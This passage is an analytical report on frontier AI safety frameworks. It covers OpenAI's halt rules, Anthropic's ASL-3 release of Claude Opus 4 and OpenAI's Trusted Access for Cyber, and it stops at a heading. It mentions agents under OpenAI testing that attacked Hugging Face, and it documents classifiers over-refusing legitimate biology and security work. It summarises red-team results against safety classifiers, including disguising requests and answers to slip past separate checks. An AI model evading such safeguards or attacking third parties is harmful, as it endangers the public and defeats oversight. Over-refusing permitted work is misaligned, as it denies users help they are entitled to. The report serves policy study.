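Version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This requirement applies in all three areas the framework now tracks (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement).

OpenAI decides what would meet that standard, so the company that has to stop can also end the stop by completing a document. A separate rule keeps this from being a mere formality by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, but OpenAI judges that too. The 2023 rule was also firmer here, because it required OpenAI to bring a critical model down to high before continuing capability work on it, and it covered models that were only forecast to become critical. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, staff predict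 that a model will become critical in cybersecurity within six months, and the company stops training it until mitigations are ready.

The instruction in version 2 also covers only development, not what OpenAI should do if a model already on sale turns out to be Critical, so it falls short of a full halt as defined here.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without them. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board "may reverse a decision", though it has to learn of the decision in time to do so. This power is clearer than the one Anthropic's board had over interim measures, where the executives only had to share their plan.

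### The promised rewrite

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical. It had not done so by 1 September 2026, when it published *Path to Astra*, which designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and still referred readers to the April 2025 framework.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment.

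OpenAI has since published parts of what such a revision might contain. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI added that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages (research, use by employees, and external release) with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

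These posts describe practices, and OpenAI does not appear to have released a third version of the Preparedness Framework with them. A stage-by-stage review would give OpenAI a regular way to hold a model inside the company without stopping work on it, which version 2 does not provide. But the November post says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and a company can change a practice described in a post more easily than a rule in its framework.

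One of the August measures is more specific than anything in version 2. If OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI also has a second framework, written to meet its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the second framework serves as OpenAI's public summary of how it assesses and reduces systemic risks.

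OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It sorts capabilities into three tiers, and in cybersecurity and biology the upper two closely follow High and Critical. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it does not tie a particular response to each tier.

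If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". If the risk is acceptable, the company may approve the model for continued development and internal use, and may deploy it. OpenAI's framework has no explicit clause on limiting a model to vetted users or withdrawing one after release. OpenAI says it tailors its safeguards to how it distributes a model, which would allow restricted access. It also says its response teams will act to "mitigate and contain incidents", which could include withdrawal. A customer or regulator could not tell from these statements when to expect either measure.

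The document usefully requires OpenAI, when it accepts a risk, to record why and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI also reassesses the risk and updates its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. This reassessment can apply to a released model, but the document sets no trigger for withdrawing one.

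### Five other companies

The other five companies' 2025 frameworks differ most in which activity they restrict. Companies revise these documents often, so the provisions described here may have changed.

Under Meta's framework of February 2025, if a model posed a high risk, the company would not release it, would limit access to a core research team, and would work on mitigations until the risk fell to moderate. If the risk was critical, Meta would stop development. Acting before release suited Meta because it had published the weights of its main models and could not restrict them afterward.

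The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework allowed general release only after a governance body approved a safety case for each dangerous capability level the model had reached. If available mitigations were not enough, the company could put deployment or further development on hold, but the framework did not require it to.

Besides its provision for trusted users, Microsoft committed to pausing development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Amazon committed not to deploy a model above a critical threshold until appropriate safeguards were in place. xAI's framework of August 2025 allowed it to reserve a model's full functionality for trusted parties, partners and government agencies. It also provided for temporarily shutting down a running system if continued operation would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. This provision is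 closer to a withdrawal clause than anything in OpenAI's two documents.

| Company and text | Options short of a halt | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Trusted parties; restricted environments; safety work only | No deployment above medium, no further capability work above high, after mitigation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "Alternative deployment conditions", including trust-based access | Halts development at Critical until it has specified adequate standards |
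| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Holds back general release until it approves a safety case | May put deployment or development on hold |
| Meta, 2025 | Keeps the model with a core research team | Stops development at critical risk |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Shares the model with defined groups of trusted users first | Pauses both if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk |
| Amazon, 2025 | Adds safeguards before deployment | Withholds deployment until safeguards are adequate |
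| xAI, 2025 | Reserves full functionality for trusted parties | May temporarily shut down a running system |

A company could follow most of these frameworks for years without a halt, as long as it judged the risk acceptable for some group of users or with some set of safeguards. The options are partly meant to allow this, but it means that much depends on how a restriction ends.

### How a restriction ends

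OpenAI sets no maximum length for a restriction and no date for reviewing one. A maximum would be a bad idea because it could force the company to release a model that was still dangerous, but a review date would be useful. Without one, a restriction can last long after the danger has passed, leaving a few favoured customers with a capability that everyone else lacks, or it can end as soon as a competitor releases something similar. The closest thing to a review date in OpenAI's texts is a check every six months on whether to update the risk report for its most capable models, and OpenAI can skip the update if their capabilities have not materially changed.

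The people who impose a restriction can also lift it. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes these decisions with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse them. No one outside the company has to agree. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing of safeguards only if the company considers it warranted and high-quality testing is available.

The evidence for trust-based access is its weakest part. OpenAI lists only one way to assess it, which is to open the model to a wider group and monitor carefully for abuse, and it lists the same gradual widening as one of the safeguards. A clean record among vetted security researchers is little evidence of what the general public would do with the model, because OpenAI chose those researchers for being unlikely to misuse it. Anthropic's old policy at least set a condition, allowing a withdrawn model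 to return once it met the ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

OpenAI said it would extend access to GPT-6 Cyber from selected customers to all approved customers in the tier "over the coming weeks", NDTV reported. This is a small step, because those customers have at least passed the same kind of vetting. Extending access later to people OpenAI has not vetted would need a different argument, about robustness or monitoring, and under version 2, OpenAI decides how strong that argument has to be.

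## Claude Opus 4: release under precautionary safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3, the first time it had applied those safeguards to a released model. It could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but had not established that it had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, calls the decision "a precautionary, provisional action". Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time and kept it at ASL-2.

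### The evidence on biological weapons

Anthropic's own tests concentrated on biology. On most of them, a low enough score let the company be confident that a model was below the threshold, but a high score did not prove that it was above. Proving that would usually require trials with human participants, which are much harder to run.

Anthropic ran one such trial, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Every participant made errors that would have been critical in practice.

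Opus 4 therefore multiplied the score by 2.53. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was only slightly below the lower threshold. If the internet group's average had been three points lower, at 22%, the ratio would have been above 2.8, and a difference that small means little with so few participants. The trial also could not have produced a ratio of 5, because a perfect score would have been only four times the internet group's.

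| Test | Anthropic's limits | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, ratio to internet group | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Virology task 1, best of five attempts | Cleared below 50%; over the line above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2, success within five attempts | Cleared below 50%; over the line above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

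Opus 4's most concerning result came from the virology tasks, which required a model to work through the long process of designing and obtaining a virus. Deloitte's experts also spent three days questioning the models and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, though it still made mistakes that would have stopped many people. Other tests were less useful. Opus 4 did slightly worse on the weapons questions than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. A test of virology questions with images could no longer distinguish between the models, because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts' average.

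Sonnet 4 was not clearly below the limits either. Both of its virology scores fell in the middle zone, which calls for further evaluation, and participants in the planning trial used an earlier, probably weaker version. Anthropic kept it at ASL-2 because it had improved much less than Opus 4 and Deloitte found it similar to Sonnet 3.7. That judgement is reasonable, but someone more cautious could have said that the danger was not ruled out for Sonnet 4 either.

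### The burden of proof

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy treated a threshold as crossed if the company could not rule this out. In making that judgment, Anthropic had to allow for improvements that outsiders could readily make to a model. It expected that there might be a substantial period when it could not rule a threshold out, even though no model was yet demonstrably close to it.

Anthropic's policy required it to apply ASL-3 once it could not rule out the danger. Its announcement understated this rule by presenting ASL-3 as a proactive choice, made because the policy allowed the company to err on the side of caution. Anthropic had made a voluntary decision earlier, after launching Sonnet 3.7, to prepare the stronger safeguards for its next leading model whether or not the tests turned out to require them. It did so partly because it expected to need practice in running them.

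### How the safeguards work

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) assumes an attacker without much expertise who needs help with a long, failure-prone process and would have to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months. The safeguards therefore target universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject. They are not meant to stop someone from learning a single fact found in reference books.

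The first layer is a set of classifiers that check requests and answers in real time. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be legitimate but are close to dangerous ones. Anthropic had a language model generate examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. The classifier that checks answers scores them as the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway through. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

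Other classifiers review conversations afterwards. They can be larger and more accurate because no customer is waiting for them, but they can't stop an answer already given. Anthropic mainly uses them to find jailbreaks that got through and to measure how often this happens. It also pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for other jailbreaks.

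When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations of it and retrain the classifier on them. In one experiment, this reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Retraining took under an hour and evaluation another hour or two, though deploying a new classifier can take days.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that, under the safeguards, effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That is tolerable if an attacker needs steady help for months, but less reassuring if a few days are enough to get a good plan that the attacker can then carry out alone. Anthropic said it had no confident view on which is the case. Its own planning trial suggests that the worry is serious, since Opus 4 gave participants a large advantage over the internet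 group within two days.

For the remaining layer, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from theft. An employee who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them, which gives the company a chance to notice. Anthropic described this limit as preliminary.

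Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The two-person rule gives some protection against these insiders, but Anthropic no longer had to show that it could stop them from stealing a model.

### Testing the classifiers

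Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack an early version of the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, offering prizes of up to $15,000. Participants had to find one method that would make the guarded model answer ten dangerous questions. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying, but nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

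That version refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues then built a less intrusive one, which blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The earlier version, not this one, had withstood thousands of hours of human attack.

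The defenses did worse in a later public challenge, which used eight questions about chemical weapons. On the first question, 339 people got past the classifiers, and four answered all eight, after 50 hours of work on average. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed with Opus 4 were smaller and tuned to refuse less, so they might be weaker. In automated tests, however, they blocked 98.3% of successful attacks collected from earlier testing, compared with 93.1% for the older system.

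A successful jailbreak may also yield poor answers. Anthropic gave eight novices a tool that applied a working jailbreak to a model with safeguards, and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. They did no better than eight people with only the internet, while a group using a model without safeguards did significantly better than both. The trial was small and tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic cautioned against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade answers as much.

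*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a common weakness in the older design, which checked requests and answers separately. Attackers could disguise both so that each looked innocent by itself. Two such attacks reduced Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The large gap between those results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

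The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers added a lightweight first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on signals the model already produces while writing its answer.

| System | Attempts by testers | Serious failures | Relative running cost | Share of real traffic refused |
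|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| With a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| With a probe as the first check | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

A serious failure here means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, which protected a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no attack that got it to answer all eight. They had found four such attacks on the older design, after 27 hours on average.

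The reduction in computation is the best supported of these results. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. At the older design's failure rate, testers would have found only three or four serious failures in 198,000 attempts, so finding one could be partly luck. Experts outside the prize scheme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with the lightweight first check, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues all work at Anthropic. They thank British and American government institutes for attacking versions of the system, but don't report those results separately.

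### Exemptions for trusted users

The refusal rate is only 0.05%, but the refusals fall mainly on people who work in biology. In the retraining experiment, the classifier wrongly blocked 17.9% of a set of advanced biology questions before retraining and 21.5% after, enough that a vaccine laboratory could find such a product unusable.

The ASL-3 Deployment Standard allows Anthropic to share a version of the model with reduced safeguards if it sets criteria for who qualifies and demonstrates that other controls give "equivalent levels of assurance". The standard's examples of such controls are vetting, secure access, monitoring, logging and incident response plans.

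Staff vet each organisation by hand, considering whether it is legitimate, has adequate security and has complied with Anthropic's rules in the past. Approved customers are exempt from certain classifier actions, but Anthropic still monitors their use and can turn the classifiers back on if it sees signs of misuse. The firms that watch black markets also look for stolen access keys belonging to exempt customers.

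Exemptions make it easier to keep the classifiers strict for everyone else. Anthropic adds that they reduce the incentive to look for jailbreaks, since people with a legitimate need can apply for access. But there is little evidence for equivalence. Testers attacked the classifiers for thousands of hours, while Anthropic supports the vetting only with its belief that the process creates "significant obstacles". It published no trial in which someone tried to obtain an exemption under false pretences or take over an exempt account. The company later went further by releasing one model in two versions with different restrictions, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

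### Why Anthropic did not need to pause

Anthropic claimed to meet the ASL-3 standards in full on the day it launched Claude Opus 4, so it did not delay the release or present any of its safeguards as a temporary substitute. If the classifiers had been two months late, it would have had to delay the release or find an interim measure under section 6.2 of its policy.

That claim depended on how Anthropic read its own standard, which required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company took this to mean placing significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that a stricter reading was possible. It argued that the burdens of perfect protection would far outweigh its benefits, and that when it wrote the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. This reading is fair, but on a stricter one, the few jailbreaks that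 testers had already found might have left a gap. Anthropic would then have needed the interim measures in section 6.2, so its choice of reading partly took the place of those measures.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its safeguards were also ready at launch, though their design differs somewhat from Anthropic's. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI first checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject such as biology, while Anthropic first checks for signs of a jailbreak.

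Precautionary classification is safer than waiting for proof because trials of real-world danger are slow, and early safeguards protect the public while the trials run. But the company may never settle whether the model needs those safeguards. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold, but it set no date for deciding and had little reason to hurry once the safeguards were running cheaply.

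The practice also works only if there are safeguards ready to apply. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4, the next level, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. It concluded that the model was far from that threshold, though it described its work on those threats as preliminary. Version 2.2 of its policy did not yet define the ASL-4 safeguards. If Anthropic had also been unable to rule out the need for ASL-4, it would have had no safeguards ready, and the same rule would have required it to withhold the model.

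## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber: capability by verified identity

Through Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI verifies users' identities and gives those it approves more help with computer security. The programme began on 5 February 2026, alongside the first OpenAI model treated as High in cybersecurity. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 judged most requests by their content and exempted a few vetted organisations. Judging requests by content works less well for hacking, because attackers and defenders routinely ask for the same things.

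OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code", meaning flaws that an attacker could use to break in. The user may be a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or a thief who has copied someone else's code, and a correct answer helps both. Even a request for an attack can be innocent. The Decoder mentions researchers who need to reproduce a known vulnerability to patch it.

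Users' own explanations are also weak evidence of their intent. Soni and Singh reported for Reuters in July 2026 that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models by presenting the work as legitimate defence. OpenAI therefore decided to assess who is asking as well as what they ask for.

### The first High model and its weaker substitute

The model released in February was GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes and tests software. According to OwnYourAI's summary of OpenAI's safety report, it was the first model to pass the thresholds in all three of the company's cyber evaluations. In one of them, a set of simulated hacking scenarios, its pass rate was 80%, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 60% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

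OpenAI described its response as precautionary but still made the model available to paying ChatGPT users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company initially held back full access through its API, the interface that lets customers' own software use a model, because full API access would have let people automate the model's use at scale.

People who had not verified their identity got GPT-5.3-Codex with two safeguards. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and classifiers checked for subtler signs of an attack. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the system sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide for programmers, says that after repeated flags, the system could send everything from an account to the weaker model until the user verified their identity or the restriction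 lapsed.

Rerouting is a mild penalty. An honest programmer still gets an answer, though a worse one, and an attacker gets help only from a model that OpenAI had not classed as High. But OpenAI did not always tell users when it rerouted them. On 12 February, while OpenAI was still adding notices to its products, a paying customer posted a log in *Ask HN* (2026) showing that GPT-5.2 had answered a request he had sent to GPT-5.3-Codex. He had checked only because the model had become slower and felt different. One log can't show whether the classifier misjudged his work or the system malfunctioned, but the programmers' guide points to dozens of similar complaints from people doing ordinary development.

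Customers whose accounts were wrongly flagged had to join Trusted Access to restore their access, so some had to show identification to get back a model they were already paying for. OpenAI said it wanted very few people to need the programme and planned to judge individual requests rather than whole accounts in most cases. It has not fully made that change, since it told users of the later GPT-5.6 that extra checks could still depend on recent account activity as well as on the request.

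Business customers can lose more, because one person's suspicious requests can get a whole company suspended if its product passes on requests from many people without labelling who sent them. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, whose rules cover later High and Critical models, says OpenAI can temporarily suspend access over suspicious traffic. If the company labels its users, OpenAI can suspend only the suspicious person, after warnings and a human review. Customers can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day period ends.

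### From one tier to three

On 14 April OpenAI added higher tiers and a model for them, GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to analyse software without the source code. On 7 May it released GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited group of defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access, and a help page from June adds details about eligibility and data.

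| | Ordinary GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone with access to the model | Approved individuals and organisations | A smaller group, at first defenders of critical infrastructure |
| What OpenAI checks | Nothing beyond the usual account checks | Identity, intended use and other signs of trustworthiness | The same, with stronger verification and separate approval |
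| Security work it supports | Reviewing and patching code, planning defences | Confirming flaws, analysing malware, testing patches | Authorised attacks on systems, to test them |
| What remains blocked | Many requests for working attacks | Stealing credentials, hiding in a network, deploying malware, attacking third parties | Work outside the approved scope |
| Data and monitoring | Usual terms, with automated monitoring | No automatic right to zero data retention | The same, with closer monitoring of use |

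Individuals can apply online. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they go through a government ID check, identity checks like those used by banks, and a check on signals such as the condition of their device. The company Persona runs the verification, and OpenAI decides who gets access. Organisations that apply describe their security work, how they want to use the model, and which accounts will use it.

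The data rules matter because OpenAI can't investigate a request it has not kept. Some business customers have "zero data retention", meaning OpenAI does not store their requests and answers. Trusted Access does not include this by default. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that the more permissive models might come with limits on such arrangements, particularly when customers reach them through another company's platform. A security team may therefore have to let OpenAI keep records of its clients' unpatched flaws, which is a real drawback because those records would be valuable to a thief.

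OpenAI trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be significantly more capable. So the public GPT-5.5 is a restricted version, and someone who gets past its refusals and classifiers has little need to pass the vetting.

### One request at each level

A security researcher may want to know whether a compiled program, one already translated into machine instructions, contains a flaw that an attacker could use. Working out what the program does from those instructions is called reverse engineering. Defenders use it to examine suspicious files and suppliers' software, but attackers also use it to look for ways to break into systems.

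If the researcher has an ordinary account, GPT-5.5 may explain what the program does but is more likely to refuse to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. In OpenAI's published example, a user asks for an exploit for a known flaw in a tool for building websites. Either the system flags the chat and invites the user to apply for Trusted Access, or the model declines and offers a scanner that shows whether a system is affected. In February, the classifiers might instead have sent the request to GPT-5.2.

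Once OpenAI has verified the researcher, GPT-5.5 should be willing to reverse-engineer the program and help confirm the flaw. Asked the same about the website tool, it writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. How far this help extends to compiled programs isn't entirely clear. In April, reverse engineering them was a special feature of GPT-5.4-Cyber. In May, OpenAI listed it among the tasks for which any approved user would meet fewer refusals. By June, it was again listing reverse engineering among the higher-risk work that might call for GPT-5.5-Cyber. A verified individual could therefore reasonably expect help with a compiled program and still be refused.

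An approved security team using GPT-5.5-Cyber can also attack a running system. In OpenAI's example, a user asks both models to use the exploit to run a harmless command on a live server. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and offers to check whether the user's own systems are exposed. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack, breaks into a test service and reports what it found.

The request in that example names a server but includes no evidence that the user has permission to attack it. OpenAI's terms require permission, and its staff can examine suspicious use afterwards. But when the model acts, the main assurance is that OpenAI has already approved the team.

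### What an identity check can establish

Checking a user's identity does not reveal what they plan to do. A penetration tester, whose job is to attack systems with their owners' permission, might also attack systems without permission. A criminal could register a security consultancy, and an intelligence service could give its staff genuine documents.

OpenAI concedes in its application form for organisations, *Request Trusted Access for Cyber*, that the checks cannot prevent all misuse, but argues that they substantially reduce the risk when combined with its other safeguards. That claim is plausible for ordinary criminals, who would have to attach a real name to a record of their attacks and could not simply open a new account after a ban. It is less convincing for hackers who work for a government that will protect them, who are among the people best able to use the extra help.

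An attacker can also avoid the check by stealing an account that has passed it. *Fake OpenAI Billing Emails Target ChatGPT Users in Credential Harvesting Phishing Scam* (Ahmed, 2026) describes emails that imitated OpenAI's billing notices to collect ChatGPT passwords and payment details. Researchers at the security company Cofense found the emails, which targeted ChatGPT users in general. They aren't evidence that anyone has taken over a trusted account, but a trusted account would be much more valuable to steal.

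OpenAI's main defence is the hardware security key, a small device that holds a secret the user never types, so a fake website can't steal it the way it could a password. From 1 June OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to have stronger account security. It later extended the requirement to all individual members and added the hardware key. Biometric Update reported a deadline of 1 September, but OpenAI later gave existing members until 1 October, almost eight months after the programme began.

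A key protects little beyond the login. It does not stop malware on a computer where the user has already logged in, or stop an employee from letting a friend use the account. Organisations could initially confirm for themselves that their staff used phishing-resistant logins. Their contract with OpenAI prohibits sharing access and requires them to report suspected intrusions immediately. This gives them a reason to be careful, but OpenAI still relies on them to notice problems.

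### Evidence on misuse and mistaken refusals

In April OpenAI announced it was expanding the programme to "thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams". The expansion was just starting, and Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* treated these figures as a plan. In February the company had also committed $10 million in API credits, which can be spent only on OpenAI's models, to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

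OpenAI also reported that Codex Security had helped fix more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities. Codex Security is a separate product that scans code and proposes repairs, so this number supports the claim that AI helps defenders but not that vetting works. Evidence about vetting would include how many applicants OpenAI rejected, how many approved users it later expelled, and how often thieves used approved accounts, but the February, April and May announcements give none of these figures.

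In April OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute so they could evaluate its cyber capabilities and safeguards. Such an evaluation can show what an approved user could do with the model, but not whether a criminal could get approved. Anthropic's evidence for its exemptions also doesn't show whether a criminal could get one.

There is more evidence of honest people being turned away, though most of it is complaints on OpenAI's own forum. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi says he is a certified bug bounty hunter who works only on systems he has permission to test, but his identity check kept failing. Another applicant, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, passed Persona's check but was still refused, and support staff could not find out why. People who get through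 rarely post about it, so these threads show that the problem exists but not how common it is. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* also describes AI companies' vetted programmes as a hindrance to legitimate defenders.

OpenAI admitted one error. It fixed a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individuals affected and apologised. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) describes a user who had been approved for more than a month, was asked to verify again and was then judged ineligible. Either OpenAI wrongly rejected this user, or the faulty process had wrongly approved them earlier. OpenAI did not say publicly which had happened, and the second possibility is the closest thing to public evidence of a false approval.

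### Large firms, small teams and excluded countries

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Axios contrasted this with Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. In its announcement, OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" for access and said it would automate more of the process over time so that staff would make fewer individual decisions.

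The criteria became less objective at the higher levels. By June they included an applicant's ability "to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a bank or a large security vendor can demonstrate more easily than someone working alone. In April OpenAI named participants including US Bank and the security company Zscaler. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that OpenAI reorganised the programme in August into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. According to OpenAI, by late November individuals could apply only for Blue, which did not include the specialised cyber models.

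The same people also face smaller barriers. An individual needs a paid plan and a hardware key, and one user reported in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* that he had lost access because his account was no longer on an eligible plan. The programme is also unavailable in some regions. Defenders there face the same attackers as everyone else, but even trustworthy ones can't qualify if OpenAI's identity checks don't cover where they live.

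Individuals have been able to apply for Trusted Access from the start, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidised access to nonprofits, operators of critical infrastructure and maintainers of open-source software. Starting with organisations is defensible for a model that can carry out attacks, since an organisation has contracts, managers and assets to lose. But subsidies don't help a skilled researcher whose country is excluded or whose documents Persona can't verify.

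Some defenders oppose selecting users at all. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and a Chinese model helped stop them. Clément Delangue, one of Hugging Face's founders, responded that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)" needed powerful models without restrictions, teiss reported. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* argues that smaller open models can match the leading ones if people build good enough software around them. If so, vetting at OpenAI mostly delays attackers who can't build that software.

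OpenAI's February announcement predicted that many companies would soon offer models with strong cyber skills, including ones with public weights, and gave this as a reason to equip defenders first. This is a good reason for broad access to the middle level, where people find and fix flaws. It is a weaker reason to provide a model that will attack a live server on request, because delaying access to that model still helps if defenders use the time to patch.

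### The seller as gatekeeper

OpenAI sells the models, writes the criteria, judges the applicants and investigates the customers it has approved. It earns money from each approval, but a bad approval mostly harms other people. Under the contract, customers must also pay third parties' claims if someone uses their access in breach of the rules, so OpenAI bears less of the cost of a mistake.

OpenAI does have reasons to be strict, since a serious attack by an approved customer would damage its reputation and invite regulation. It states that no purchase guarantees access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that government applicants were being vetted the same way as commercial ones. OpenAI also holds the usage records, so an outside body would need access to sensitive data to vet customers as well as OpenAI can.

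None of this helps an applicant whom OpenAI has wrongly refused. The contract lets the company suspend an organisation "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. Support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed explanation would show fraudsters what to change. But OpenAI already has people review some API users' suspensions, and it could offer refused applicants a similar review without telling them how the checks work.

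## Claude Mythos Preview: a model limited to selected organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to sell to the public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, for defensive use. Anthropic chose these organisations itself, whereas anyone can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber.

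Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners for the programme, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (2026), Carvão called this a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

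### What the model could do

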